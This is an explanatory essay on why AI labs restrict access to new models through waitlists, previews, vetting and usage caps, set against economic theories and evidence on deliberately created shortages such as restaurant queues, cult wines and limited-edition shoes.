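# Artificial scarcity and safety gating in frontier AI releases

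## What counts as an artificial shortage, and how do AI labs limit access?

An artificial shortage is one the seller could have avoided. Concert promoters, restaurants and wineries often sell popular things at prices where demand exceeds supply, and economists have several theories about why. AI companies present a similar puzzle. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have repeatedly announced new models but let only some people use them, often citing safety.

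In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to a consortium of technology companies (InfoQ, *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access*, 2026). The software developer Simon Willison accepted the safety reason for the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry, was scornful in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, pointing out that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after the announcement and that two months later anyone could buy access with some guardrails added. Another possible reason for the restriction was expense. According to The Information, Anthropic had called Mythos "a large, compute-intensive model" and "very expensive"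 in a draft blog post that it made public by accident.

### Prices, queues and two kinds of artificial scarcity

Suppose a venue has 100 places priced at $20, and 300 people want one at that price. Excess demand, the amount buyers want at the current price beyond what the seller supplies, is 200 places. If each extra dollar puts off five people, the market-clearing price, at which buyers want exactly the amount on sale, is $60. A venue that stays at $20 takes in $2,000 instead of $6,000. It also has to ration the places, which means using something other than price to decide which 100 of the 300 people get in. A queue favours people with time to spare, a lottery gives everyone one chance in three, and a list lets the seller choose.

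According to *The hidden shortages of the market economy*, an essay from the Law and Political Economy (LPE) Project, when supply cannot grow, a seller can either raise the price until demand falls to match supply or keep the price unchanged and let people queue until the goods run out. The essay favours queuing as the fairer method.

Fairness does explain some low prices. The free online textbook CORE Econ gives the example of the 2012 London Olympics, whose organisers received 22 million applications for 7 million tickets. In a stylised version of one event, 70,000 people want 40,000 seats at £100, and a price of £225 would clear the market. The organisers held a lottery instead, which let in some people who would never have paid £225. Anyone who won a ticket and resold it could make at least £125 that the organisers had given up. Fairness is a less obvious explanation for the prices at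 Momofuku Ko, a 12-seat New York restaurant with a $175 lunch menu, where online reservations typically sold out in three seconds. Its owner once auctioned a single reservation for $2,870. The auction was for charity, so the bid overstates what a table is worth, but probably not by enough to explain the whole difference between the bid and the menu price.

In *Underpricing and Perceived Scarcity*, the economists Okhunjanov, McCluskey and Mittelhammer suggest a commercial motive for creating a shortage, because a visible one can make a product seem special and so raise what people will pay for it later. A branding shortage occurs when a seller deliberately prices a product below the market-clearing level so that the visible excess demand makes it seem desirable.

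The phrase "artificial scarcity" more often refers to a monopolist restricting output to raise the price. Suppose the same venue has 300 places, no competitors and no extra cost per guest. It earns the most by charging $40, when 200 people come and pay $8,000 in total. Filling the room would mean charging $20 and earning only $6,000, so the monopolist leaves 100 seats empty, and 100 people who would have paid $20 stay at home. Everyone willing to pay the posted price still gets in. In a branding shortage, by contrast, the price is low enough that the room fills and some people willing to pay it are turned away.

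People on AI waitlists would accept the posted price, which is sometimes zero, but have to wait for access. A firm can combine this kind of rationing with a deliberate limit on supply. Okhunjanov and colleagues note that a firm can create a capacity limit "by design". They give the example of Nike, which makes few pairs of its limited-edition shoes and prices them below what they fetch on resale. A small supply alone is therefore weak evidence of the seller's purpose.

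### How labs restrict access

Labs have six main ways of limiting access to a model. They differ in who goes without and in what that person sees.

| Form | Who goes without | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Open waitlist | People who have signed up and not yet reached the front | A sign-up form, then a wait of uncertain length |
| Invite code | Anyone who does not know somebody with a code to spare | A login page with a box for the code |
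| Limited preview | Everyone outside a small group that the lab chose | An announcement of a model they cannot use |
| Trusted access | The general public, and applicants who fail the vetting | An application form about identity and purpose, and a more restricted model in the meantime |
| Staged release | Later groups, for a time | A promised date, or a smaller version of the model |
| Usage caps | Nobody entirely, but heavy users lose part of what they want | A notice that they have reached a limit, often with a time when it resets |

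Mythos Preview began as a limited preview. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offered the model only to "an initial allow-list of organizations", according to its *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). Companies critical to the internet and maintainers of open-source software had priority.

By late 2026 Anthropic had turned the list into an application procedure. Security teams and life scientists can apply for the current version through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The model has a public price, starting at $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output (a token is a chunk of text, often a word or part of one). But customers can't buy access without being vetted, so access is limited by vetting rather than price. Everyone else can use Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model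 with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. Anthropic reports that the public version scored 74.6% on one benchmark of scientific research tasks and the vetted version scored 75.3%, which suggests that the public loses very little outside the restricted subjects.

Safety gating covers limits on who may use a model and on what it will do for them, when the purpose is to prevent harm. Anthropic limited what its model would do when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. Certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying models went automatically to a weaker model, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, called the settings "deliberately more conservative" and acknowledged that the weaker model would also receive some legitimate scientific and security work. Users who never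 ask about these subjects may not notice the restriction.

Labs also combine these forms. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to selected organisations in September 2026, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers. It also caps developers' usage. Its technical page for developers, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists limits of 1 million tokens a minute for the "Build" tier and 40 million for the "Grow" tier, and customers move up automatically as they use and spend more.

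*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) summarises the terms researchers use for these arrangements. Solaiman described release as a gradient from fully closed to fully open. Shevlane introduced "structured access", in which the developer offers a model through a controlled interface so that it can monitor use and withdraw access. Toh and Jain want regulating bodies, rather than developers, to sort users into tiers. Most of the forms in the table require the developer to keep the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on computers it controls. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot cap or revoke their use of those copies. A staged release can work without that control, since a developer can publish the weights of a small version and hold back the larger ones.

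### Why a model on the internet can run short

A software company can supply one more copy of most digital goods, such as a word processor, for next to nothing, so any shortage of copies would have to be artificial. A language model is different because each answer takes new computation. Inference compute, the computing power needed to run a trained model for its users, grows with the size of the model, the number of users and how much each of them uses it. Lennart Heim, a specialist in AI and computing, explained in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* that if ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, they need close to 100 times the compute.

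Flat monthly fees work poorly for chatbots for the same reason. Someone who uses a chatbot ten times as much costs the provider roughly ten times as much, whereas a heavy user of Google's office software costs Google little more than a light user does. Heim says this is why usage caps fall mostly on subscription plans.

Adding compute takes time because it requires more chips, data centres and electricity. Labs often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers will want it, as Axios explained in *AI's compute wars* (2026). They lose customers if they buy too little and could go bankrupt if they buy far too much. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has signalled that he would rather lose some customers for a while than take that risk.

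In late March 2026, some of Claude's heaviest users exhausted a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reports that Anthropic was counting use more strictly at peak times (8am to 2pm Eastern on weekdays), while OpenAI set new daily limits for Plus subscribers and closed its video generator, Sora, partly to free up computing capacity. Google also capped use of its Gemini models by Meta, a very large customer, after demand exceeded capacity, and Meta told its staff to conserve tokens, according to Constantin's *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times.

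A capacity shortage arises when a seller lacks the computers to serve everyone at the current price. A lab in this position could raise prices until demand matched its capacity, but Heim observes that labs have so far preferred to cap usage "so everybody gets the experience". Competition is probably part of the reason labs keep prices low even though scarce chips limit supply. When Anthropic capped peak-hour use, OpenAI said it would double its own limits.

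The supply of compute for serving users is also not entirely fixed. Heim cites reports that about 60% of compute goes to research and development. If so, a lab could serve more users by running fewer experiments. The shortage would still be real, but it would depend partly on how the lab chose to divide its compute.

### Reasons a lab might have for turning users away

At least seven motives could lead a lab to restrict a model.

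- The lab may want the shortage for its own sake, because a visible queue makes the model look desirable.
- It may lack the inference compute to serve everyone at the price it has chosen.
- It may expect some users to do harm with the model, or want defenders to have it before attackers do, which was the reason AWS gave for the limits on Mythos Preview.
- Competitors may be copying the model by distillation, which means training a new model on its answers; Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three rival labs of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.
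- A small group of early users can find faults before millions of people meet them.
- The lab may prefer to serve its most valuable customers first, and caps that rise with spending have that effect, although OpenAI describes its own as a means to "fair and reliable access".
- A government may have asked for the restriction.

Several of these can apply to a single launch. In June 2026 OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. It said it was starting with a limited preview at the US government's request, that testing would continue during the preview, and that the model came with its "most robust safety stack to date". A preview for 20 companies also takes far less inference compute than a public launch, though this may or may not have influenced the decision. The government's degree of control over the list of companies is a little unclear. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the companies'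 participation with the government, while Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved it.

All of these motives would have looked the same to a developer outside the 20 companies, since each leaves some people with the model and others waiting for it. A lab's stated reason, even if sincere, does not settle which motive delayed wider access. A lab may believe that its model is dangerous and also lack the computers to release it widely, in which case the danger may have made no difference to the date. To judge whether a motive mattered, one would need to know whether the lab would have opened access sooner without it. Outsiders cannot observe that directly, but they can observe who was on the list, what the lab charged, when the restriction ended and what had changed by then. It is unclear how far such evidence can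 separate one motive from another.

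## How can a firm profit from charging too little and turning buyers away?

A firm that could sell everything at a higher price gives up revenue on each unit it sells for less. A deliberate shortage is profitable only if it brings in more than that elsewhere, usually later. Economists have suggested several ways it could. Buyers may want a product more because other people want it, or take the shortage as evidence that the product is good. A shortage can also rush people into buying before they have made up their minds, and a low price during a surge in demand can keep regular customers loyal.

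### Demand that feeds on demand

In *A Note on Restaurant Pricing and Other Examples of Social Influences on Price* (1991), the economist Gary Becker asked why a popular restaurant with a queue outside doesn't raise its prices. He assumed that the more people want something, the more a typical customer wants it.

Suppose a restaurant has 50 seats and 200 potential customers. If nobody else were interested, the keenest customer would pay about $40 for dinner, the next 20 cents less, and so on down to the 200th, who would pay nothing. Each customer will also pay 50 cents extra for every person who wants a table. When all 200 want one, this adds $100 to what everyone will pay, so even the least keen customer would pay $100. The restaurant charges $100, fills its seats and turns 150 people away.

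Raising the price to $101 would empty the restaurant. The five least keen customers would lose interest, and popularity would then add only $97.50 to what each person would pay, which would put off another 13. Each drop in demand would make the restaurant less appealing, so the number of people who want a table would fall from 182 to 150, then to 70, then to none. The restaurant would not do better with a full room and no queue either, because if only 50 people wanted a table, the fiftieth would pay just $55.

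Returning the price to $100 would not bring the customers back. Nobody will pay more than $40 for dinner in an empty restaurant, so the price would have to fall below $40 before a crowd could form again. Becker's theory thus explains why it is much easier to go out of fashion than to come into it. The restaurant should also charge less than $100 to begin with, because at $100 the loss of a single customer sets off the same collapse. At $90 it could lose 30 customers and win them back.

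Becker also wanted to explain why such restaurants don't expand. The restaurant in the example should, since 150 more people are ready to pay $100. Staying small makes more sense if customers value a table partly because others can't get one, since extra seats would then reduce what every customer is willing to pay. Okhunjanov and colleagues quote Becker's remark that people get utility from competing for goods "not available to everyone who wants them".

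Karni and Levin (1994) used Becker's assumption to explain how two neighbouring restaurants with similar menus can have very different numbers of customers. But Courty and Nasiry (2013) point out in *Product Launches and Buying Frenzies* that the resulting equilibrium can be unstable and the excess demand very small.

The queue in Becker's restaurant raises what people will pay that same evening, whereas Okhunjanov and colleagues model a delayed effect. The firm in their model has a fixed capacity and can sell all of it at the market-clearing price. If it charges less, it sells the same number of units and some buyers go without. They assume that this shortage raises demand in the next period, and that demand rises more the further the price is below the market-clearing level.

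Whether the strategy pays depends on three prices and a discount factor, which is the value today of a dollar received next period. Write *P* for the market-clearing price, *P*₁ for the launch price, *P*₂ for the later price and δ for the discount factor. Underpricing pays if

*P*₁ + δ*P*₂ > *P* + δ*P*.

Suppose a firm has 100 units to sell in each of two periods, a clearing price of $100 and a discount factor of 0.9. Charging $100 both times brings in $10,000 now and $10,000 later, which is worth $9,000 today, for a total of $19,000. If the firm launches at $80 instead, it takes in $8,000, so it comes out ahead only if its second-period revenue is worth more than $11,000 today. That requires a later price above $122.22, because the $20 a unit given up at launch is equivalent to $22.22 a unit in the second period.

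A 22% price increase is a large effect to expect from a queue, but the required increase is much smaller if the effect lasts. If the firm underprices once, at $80, and can charge the higher price in every later period, any higher price above $102.22 makes the underpricing profitable. For longer and more complicated price paths, Okhunjanov and colleagues compare the clearing price with a weighted average of the prices the firm charges, giving more weight to earlier periods. They prove that some path of underpricing is profitable if the firm is patient enough and the price it can eventually charge is high enough.

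This is a weak result, since it starts from the assumption that scarcity raises later demand. Experiments and sales data are needed to test whether real shortages have that effect. The result also depends on the assumption that the extra demand from each further round of underpricing eventually fades to nothing. A firm following this strategy would therefore stop underpricing at some point and charge as much as buyers would pay. Until then, resellers can collect much of the money the firm gives up, as with the Olympic tickets.

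*Sellouts, Beliefs, and Bandwagon Behavior* (Vikander, 2014) shows that a firm can also profit from an apparent shortage without turning anybody away. Vikander's buyers, like Becker's, prefer popular things, but they can see only how many units a firm sold, not how many people wanted one.

Suppose a promoter knows that 200 people want to see a band, but the public thinks any number from 100 to 500 is equally likely. In a 500-seat hall, the public would see 300 empty seats and know that only 200 people wanted to come. In a 200-seat hall, the concert sells out, and the public learns only that at least 200 people wanted to come. Its best estimate is now 350, the middle of the range from 200 to 500, so people who like popular bands will pay more for the next concert.

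Underpricing to sell out would hardly be worthwhile for the promoter of a band with 480 fans. A sellout in a 480-seat hall would raise the public's estimate of the band's following from 480 to 490, and the promoter would have no room for extra customers next time. Vikander finds that this is why sellouts tend to occur when demand is low. The firm charges less than usual at first to ensure a sellout, and more than usual afterwards.

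In Vikander's model, buyers draw the right conclusions from sales figures but overlook that the seller, who knew the true demand, also chose the capacity. Fans at a sold-out concert, for example, don't wonder why the promoter booked such a small hall. Some evidence for this assumption comes from cinema, where audiences overestimate films that studios have withheld from early reviewers. In an earlier version of the paper, *Capacity Constraints and Beliefs about Demand* (2011), the strategy works even when very few buyers are naive, because better-informed buyers also pay more for something that the naive ones have made popular.

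The same paper mentions the Boston Red Sox, a baseball team that celebrated 600 consecutive sellouts with a public ceremony. Critics accused the team of prolonging the streak by selling tickets to resellers, who did not always find fans to take them.

Some buyers prefer things that few other people have. *Selling to Conspicuous Consumers* (Tereyağoğlu and Veeraraghavan, 2012) calls these buyers snobs and finds that scarcity is profitable only when they make up a moderate share of the market. If there are few snobs, the firm does better by selling cheaply to everyone, and if there are many, each unit is so profitable that the firm makes too many for the product to stay scarce. Snobs also have to believe that the product will stay scarce, and they can't inspect the firm's production plans. An expensive production process helps convince them, because a firm with high costs is unlikely to risk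 making too many units.

### Shortage as a signal of quality

Buyers often can't judge a product before using it, and any seller can call its product excellent. A costly signal is an action that persuades because it would cost too much for someone whose claim was false. A shortage can be a costly signal of quality only if it hurts the seller of a bad product more than the seller of a good one.

Bandyopadhyay, Dong and Qin (2018), in *A Signaling Theory of Limited Supply*, argue that a high-quality firm always forgoes less profit on lost sales than a low-quality firm. For example, if good products cost more to make, the high-quality firm earns less on each sale at any given price, so it loses less when it turns a buyer away.

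Suppose 100 buyers would each pay $100 for a good product and $30 for a bad one. The good product costs $60 to make and the bad one $10. A seller who admits that its product is bad earns $20 on each of 100 sales, or $2,000. If it could sell all 100 units as good ones at $100, it would earn $9,000. But if buyers believe a $100 product is good only when the seller offers 22 units or fewer, an imitator would earn at most $1,980, slightly less than it would by being honest. The good firm earns $880 from its 22 sales. It would earn $4,000 if buyers could recognise quality, but if they thought its product was bad, they would pay only $30 for something that costs $60 to make.

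A shortage can distinguish the good firm from the imitator because each lost sale costs the good firm $40 and the imitator $90. Wasteful advertising would not work here because the same campaign would cost both firms the same amount. To deter the imitator, the good firm would have to spend at least $7,000, and it can't earn more than $4,000.

Production costs can't be the whole explanation, however. Stock and Balachander (2005), in *The Making of a "Hot Product"*, find that scarcity is most useful as a signal when good and bad products cost nearly the same to make. The signal in their theory depends on some buyers already knowing the quality. *Scarcity Strategies Under Quasi-Bayesian Social Learning*, by Papanastasiou, Bakshi and Savva, describes the theory as one in which uninformed customers take scarcity to mean that better-informed customers chose to buy.

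This strategy works best with a moderate number of informed buyers. If hardly any buyers were informed, the others could learn little from a shortage about what knowledgeable people think, and if nearly all were informed, few would be left to persuade. It also helps if people would pay little for a bad version and differ widely in what they would pay for a good one. Stock and Balachander think these conditions explain why firms use scarcity for specialty products but not for commodities, staples or entirely new kinds of product.

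Papanastasiou and colleagues note that the signal fails when uninformed buyers can see whether informed people bought the product, or can ask them. Assuming they can't was reasonable for some goods in 2005, but it is harder to defend for a famous product with thousands of online reviews. Vikander adds that Stock and Balachander's result holds only if the firm cannot change its price over time.

### Rushing buyers, choosing reviewers and keeping regulars

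People who don't yet know how much they will like a new product usually prefer to find out before they buy it. *Buying Frenzies and Seller-Induced Excess Demand* (DeGraba, 1995) shows why a monopolist might want to stop them from waiting.

Suppose 100 people are considering a new gadget. Half will turn out to value it at $100 and half at $20, but none of them knows yet which half they belong to, so on average it is worth $60 to them. Once everyone knows, the seller can do no better than sell 50 units at $100, for $5,000. It can make more by selling before they know. If it stocks only 90 units and charges $59, anyone who waits while the others buy will find none left. All 100 therefore try to buy, the seller takes in $5,310, and ten people are turned away. If the seller had stocked 100 units, a customer could have safely waited to learn what the gadget was worth to them before buying.

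The price in a buying frenzy is not especially low. To sell 90 units to buyers who already knew how much they valued the product, the seller would have had to charge $20. DeGraba's buyers pay more on average than they would have if they had all waited.

The example assumes that the seller never makes more gadgets, but most manufacturers do, and customers who expect a second batch have less reason to hurry. In Courty and Nasiry's model, the firm can produce again after the launch. It can still profit from an initial frenzy if customers are unsure enough about what the product is worth to them and would rather have it sooner, though not at any price. This may be why new kinds of phone attract frenzies and later imitations do not, since people already know roughly what they will get from an imitation.

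Papanastasiou and colleagues argue that when people have to queue for a product, the biggest enthusiasts get it first and tend to write the most favourable reviews. Later customers see a high average rating and don't allow enough for the fact that it came from fans. As evidence, the researchers show that average Amazon ratings for the first three iPads declined after each launch. They also quote a former head of Apple's advertising agency in Europe, who said of the iPod that "we had to manage to make sure we under-supplied the demand".

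The launch shouldn't be too small, because a handful of reviews will have little influence on buyers. In the paper's formula, buyers multiply the average rating by a weight that rises with the number of reviews. With one set of the paper's values, the weight is *n*/(*n* + 25) for *n* reviews. Suppose the average rating is 1 point above expectations with 25 reviewers, all devoted fans, 0.8 points above with 100 reviewers, and 0.5 with 400. The weights are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.94, so the next customers raise their opinion of the product by 0.5, 0.64 and 0.47 points. The firm should stop at around 100 units even if 400 people want one.

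The strategy works only under two conditions. First, the product can't be much better than people expect, because then the firm earns more by charging a high price and relying on the product's quality. Second, the firm must keep the same price throughout. If it can charge more at launch, only enthusiasts will buy, and the firm will get the same favourable reviews and more revenue without a shortage. In the paper's simulations, firms that kept one price and met all launch demand earned 23% less on average than firms that could change their prices. A deliberate shortage reduced the difference to 13%. Customers were sometimes better off too, since firms that used shortages tended to charge less.

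Firms also hold prices down to benefit existing customers. *Why Do Firms Contrive Shortages?* (Haddock and McChesney, 1994) describes buyers who have put effort into learning about a particular product. If its maker raised the price whenever demand surged, that effort would be partly wasted, and customers would be less inclined to make it in future. So the firm keeps its price steady during the surge and rations the product. It serves loyal customers first, largely ignores newcomers, and discourages resale.

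Gilbert and Klemperer (2000), in *An Equilibrium Theory of Rationing*, make a similar argument about customers who must spend money before they can use a product. A business might have to spend $5 adapting its equipment to a product worth $50 to it. If the supplier charges $50 whenever demand is high, the business gains nothing and won't adapt. If the supplier promises to charge $30 and the business has an even chance of being served, it can expect to gain $10, so the $5 is worth spending and the supplier ends up with more customers. Dennis Carlton's *The Theory of Allocation and Its Implications for Marketing and Industrial Structure* (1991) reports that firms in several industries ration similarly, by refusing new customers and putting established ones on quotas.

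Economists disagree about resale. Haddock and McChesney expect firms to discourage it, but Liu and Schiraldi (2014), in *Buying frenzies in durable-goods markets*, think a launch shortage is worthwhile because of the second-hand market. Some early buyers of a durable product later find that they don't value it much, and the chance to resell it makes it more valuable to them at the start.

### What an outsider would see, and which conditions a frontier model meets

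All of these theories involve people who want a product and can't have it, or who think that others can't, but their other predictions differ.

| Explanation | What an observer would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Popularity attracts customers (Becker) | A queue that lasts for years at an unchanged price, while a similar rival has room to spare |
| Scarcity raises later demand (Okhunjanov and colleagues) | Resale prices above the official price, and a higher official price at later releases |
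| Sellouts exaggerate popularity (Vikander) | A small supply and publicity about selling out, with no figures for unmet demand |
| Shortage signals quality (Stock and Balachander; Bandyopadhyay and colleagues) | Scarcity while buyers cannot judge the product, and less of it once they can |
| Shortage rushes buyers (DeGraba; Courty and Nasiry) | A rush at launch, before people have had time to learn what the product is worth to them |
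| Early buyers write better reviews (Papanastasiou and colleagues) | Plentiful supply soon afterwards at the same price, and falling average ratings |
| Steady prices keep customers loyal (Haddock and McChesney) | A shortage that starts with a jump in demand or costs, and better treatment for established customers |

Shortages can also be honest mistakes. Debo and van Ryzin (2009), in *Creating Sales with Stock-outs*, point out that firms often have to commit to a production run long before they know how many people will want an innovative product, so some will underestimate demand. Tereyağoğlu and Veeraraghavan warn that it is hard to tell a deliberate shortage from a bad forecast, because outsiders rarely have full information about production.

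Most of the theories of deliberate shortage require a product without close substitutes, because otherwise the firm loses disappointed buyers to competitors. Frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, meet this condition only in part. Few companies can build one, and users have preferences among them, but competitors try to attract disappointed users, as OpenAI did when Anthropic capped peak-hour use. A lead over rivals may also be short, so nobody would wait eight years for a particular AI model. A wine writer quoted by Okhunjanov and colleagues had a brother who had spent that long on a winery's waiting list.

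Outsiders must also be able to see that there is a shortage, even if they can't tell exactly how large it is. An open waitlist does this well. If the lab doesn't publish the number of people on it, outsiders can imagine any number they like, which is the situation Vikander describes. A limited preview is less informative. The public could see how few companies had GPT-5.6 at first, but not how many others would have paid for it. Access to a model also rarely has an open resale market, so observers can't estimate the market-clearing price from resale prices, as they can with wine.

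Frontier labs easily meet the condition of repeat sales. Subscribers pay every month and new models appear several times a year, so a lab could soon profit from a reputation gained at one launch. Unlike a vineyard, which can't grow much more wine, a lab could do this without raising prices, by adding computers and selling to more people. In the worked example, a firm that launched at $80 and then returned to $100 would come out ahead if it sold at least 123 units in the second period instead of 100. This ignores the cost of supplying the extra 23, which for a lab would be substantial. The demand might also impress investors, a benefit these theories of customer behaviour don't cover.

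The more specialised conditions fit unevenly. A buying frenzy seems unlikely among monthly subscribers, who can try a model and cancel, but is more plausible among businesses that sign long contracts. Shortage is a poor signal of a model's quality once thousands of people have tested it and published their opinions. It might be a better signal during a preview, when outsiders can't try the model. A preview also fits the theory about favourable reviewers fairly well, since the lab can pick enthusiasts as its first users without needing a queue to find them. Limits that rise as a customer spends more, like OpenAI's, resemble the treatment of loyal buyers that Haddock and McChesney predict, but a lab that was simply short of computers would also have reason to set them.

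A shortage created for branding costs a lab less when the lab really is short of computing capacity. The firm that Okhunjanov and colleagues study sells everything it can supply whether its price is high or low, so underpricing costs it only the difference in price. A lab with idle computers would also lose the revenue from every paying customer it turned away. The labs with the most to gain from a deliberately low price may therefore be the ones that could not have served everyone anyway, and evidence that a lab was short of compute does not rule out a marketing motive.

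## Do shortages make buyers want a product more?

Most theories of profitable shortages assume that scarcity makes a product more attractive. Researchers have looked for this effect in sales records and in experiments. Sales records show what people paid, but a scarce product may have been more popular from the start. Experimenters avoid that problem by choosing at random who sees a product described as scarce, but their participants rarely spend their own money.

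### Wine, cars and shoes

Okhunjanov and colleagues tested their theory on cult wines, which wineries sell directly only to customers on an allocation list. Their data cover 14 wineries in California and the Walla Walla region of Washington and Oregon from 2016 to 2020. All 14 had a waiting list to join the allocation list. The average bottle cost $190 from the winery and $307 on the resale market.

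The researchers asked whether a wider gap between the two prices in one year was followed by a higher resale price the next. Their regression uses winery fixed effects to remove lasting differences between wineries. Some versions also remove changes that affected all the wines in a given year, or control for critics' scores and the number of cases produced. Each extra percentage point in the gap was associated with a resale price 0.21% to 0.26% higher the following year, based on at most 192 observations.

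Even if scarcity caused this increase, the return to a winery would be modest. Suppose a wine resells for $300 and the winery charges $200, a gap of 50%. Cutting the winery's price to $187.50 widens the gap to 60%, which would raise next year's resale price by $6 to $8. The winery gives up $12.50 a bottle, so it comes out ahead only if the increase lasts at least two years and the winery raises its own price enough to recover more than it gave up.

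But scarcity may not have been the cause. The fixed effects are for wineries rather than individual wines, and one winery, Cayuse, has nine wines in the data. If collectors always prefer one Cayuse wine to another and the winery charges similar prices for both, the favourite will have a wider gap and a higher resale price every year, even if scarcity has no effect. Every wine in the data also had a waiting list, so the data include no similar wines that anyone could buy to serve as a comparison.

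Balachander, Liu and Stock (2009), in *An Empirical Analysis of Scarcity Strategies in the Automobile Industry*, found that American consumers preferred cars that had been relatively scarce at launch. Popular cars sell out faster, so low stocks can be a result of demand as well as a cause. The researchers tested whether uncertainty about demand had produced the shortages, but found more support for the theory that scarcity signals quality than for this explanation or for buying frenzies. Low stocks can also reduce sales by leaving buyers with fewer colours and options. *Does Adding Inventory Increase Sales?*, a study of US car dealerships, notes this but still reports evidence of a scarcity effect.

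An auction of sandals provides better evidence that people value rarity itself. StockX, an online marketplace for shoes and streetwear, sold a design by the celebrity jeweller Ben Baller in red and black. It expected similar demand for both colours but deliberately offered fewer red pairs, and it also varied the supply by size. Bidders could see how many pairs were available. *Consumer Demand with Social Influences* analyses the 10,075 bids and estimates that doubling the number of pairs reduced what people would pay by 8% to 15%, although its simpler regressions imply only about 3% to 6%.

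Bidders offered real money, and StockX had not chosen the quantities to match demand. But the auction had no queue, because the sandals went to the highest bidders, who all paid the lowest winning bid, roughly the market-clearing price. The result suggests that people will pay more for something few others will own, but it doesn't show that they will pay more because a seller has set a low price and turned other buyers away.

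### What the experiments found

In a typical experiment, some participants see a product described as scarce and others see the same product without that description. *Scarcity tactics in marketing* (Barton, Zlatevska and Oppewal, 2022) combined 416 results from 131 studies. On average, scarcity raised people's stated intention to buy by 0.31 standard deviations, so a typical participant told the product was scarce was keener to buy it than about 62% of the comparison group. Scarcity had a larger effect on how popular people thought the product was (0.71) and a smaller one on their general attitude towards it (0.15).

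The researchers distinguish three sources of scarcity: high demand (a half-empty shelf), limited supply (a small edition), and limited time (an offer that ends on a fixed date). The differences between their average effects on the intention to buy were small enough that they could be due to chance, but the effects varied more between kinds of product.

| Kind of product | High demand | Limited supply | Limited time |
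|---|---|---|---|
| All products | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Bought for practical use | 0.41 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Bought for pleasure | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Important to the buyer | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Used where others can see | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Used mostly out of sight | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

Some of these averages come from very few results (only six for time limits on practical products), so the exact figures are unreliable, but the general pattern is plausible. Someone may want a designer handbag because few other people have one, whereas a half-empty shelf of washing powder suggests other shoppers have found it worth buying. Shi, Li and Chumnumpan (2020), in *The Use of Product Scarcity in Marketing*, trace these reactions to competing needs to be different from other people and to fit in with them. They add that some people buy scarce things to avoid regretting a missed chance.

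A second meta-analysis reached a different conclusion about which source of scarcity works best. *A meta-analysis on the effects of product scarcity* (Ladeira, Lim and colleagues, 2023) combined 335 results from 37 articles and found a similar average effect, 0.28. But scarcity due to high demand had an effect of 0.55, compared with only 0.19 for scarcity due to limited supply. Part of the disagreement may be because Ladeira and colleagues counted changes in a product's desirability and perceived value as "purchase decisions", while Barton and colleagues made their comparison using only intentions to buy.

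An open waitlist for an AI model most resembles scarcity caused by high demand, because people who join it will assume many others are ahead of them. A limited preview is more like a limited edition, since the lab decides how many users to admit. Invite codes partly resemble both, because the lab limits the number of codes and people can see others asking for them. None of these is much like a time-limited offer, which anyone can accept before the deadline. The categories overlap, though, and Barton and colleagues note that buyers often can't tell whether high demand or limited supply caused a shortage.

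Only 24 of the 416 results measured actual behaviour, and only six came from field studies. Students supplied about four-fifths of the results on intentions to buy. They responded somewhat more strongly than members of the public (0.34 against 0.23), though this difference could be due to chance. The average effect was 0.35 in dissertations and 0.31 in peer-reviewed work. This is mildly reassuring, because weak results may be less likely to go unreported in dissertations than in journal articles.

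### Anger, lost sales and suspicion

A shortage also disappoints people. Hamilton and Hosany's *On the Strategic Use of Product Scarcity in Marketing* cites research in which consumers who failed to get a product advertised as scarce became angry and switched to competitors. Other people buy in haste and regret it. Customers react less badly to "sold out" than to "unavailable". When a product runs out unexpectedly, they may prefer a substitute from the same brand, which is encouraging for a lab that can offer its previous model to people on a waitlist.

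Nike uses shortages on some customers and tries to avoid them with others. Collectors compete for its limited editions, and they lost interest in the Panda Dunk shoe after Nike made too many. But limited editions make up only about 5% of the sneaker industry. Someone who just wants to go running may be equally happy with Adidas, so a shortage is more likely to lose Nike a sale than to gain it a loyal customer. Nike lost sales this way when runners set records in its VaporFly shoe and it couldn't fill all the orders.

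*The Dark Side of Scarcity Promotions* (Kristofferson, McFerran and colleagues, 2017) argues that advertisements for scarce products can also make people aggressive by leading them to see other shoppers as competitors. The researchers ran seven studies with more than 1,100 participants in total, according to ASU News' *ASU team researches why shoppers become Black Friday brawlers* (2016). In one, 140 students saw an advertisement for a $50 iPhone and then played a shooting game. Those who read that only three phones were available fired an average of 42 shots, compared with 37 for those who read that there were more than 3,000. The extra shots didn't improve their scores.

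In another study, the researchers sent students to buy a chocolate bar from a vending machine rigged to jam, and a hidden camera recorded their reactions. Students who had seen the advertisement for three phones were more likely to hit, kick or shake the machine. They scored roughly half a standard deviation higher than the others on a combined measure of aggression.

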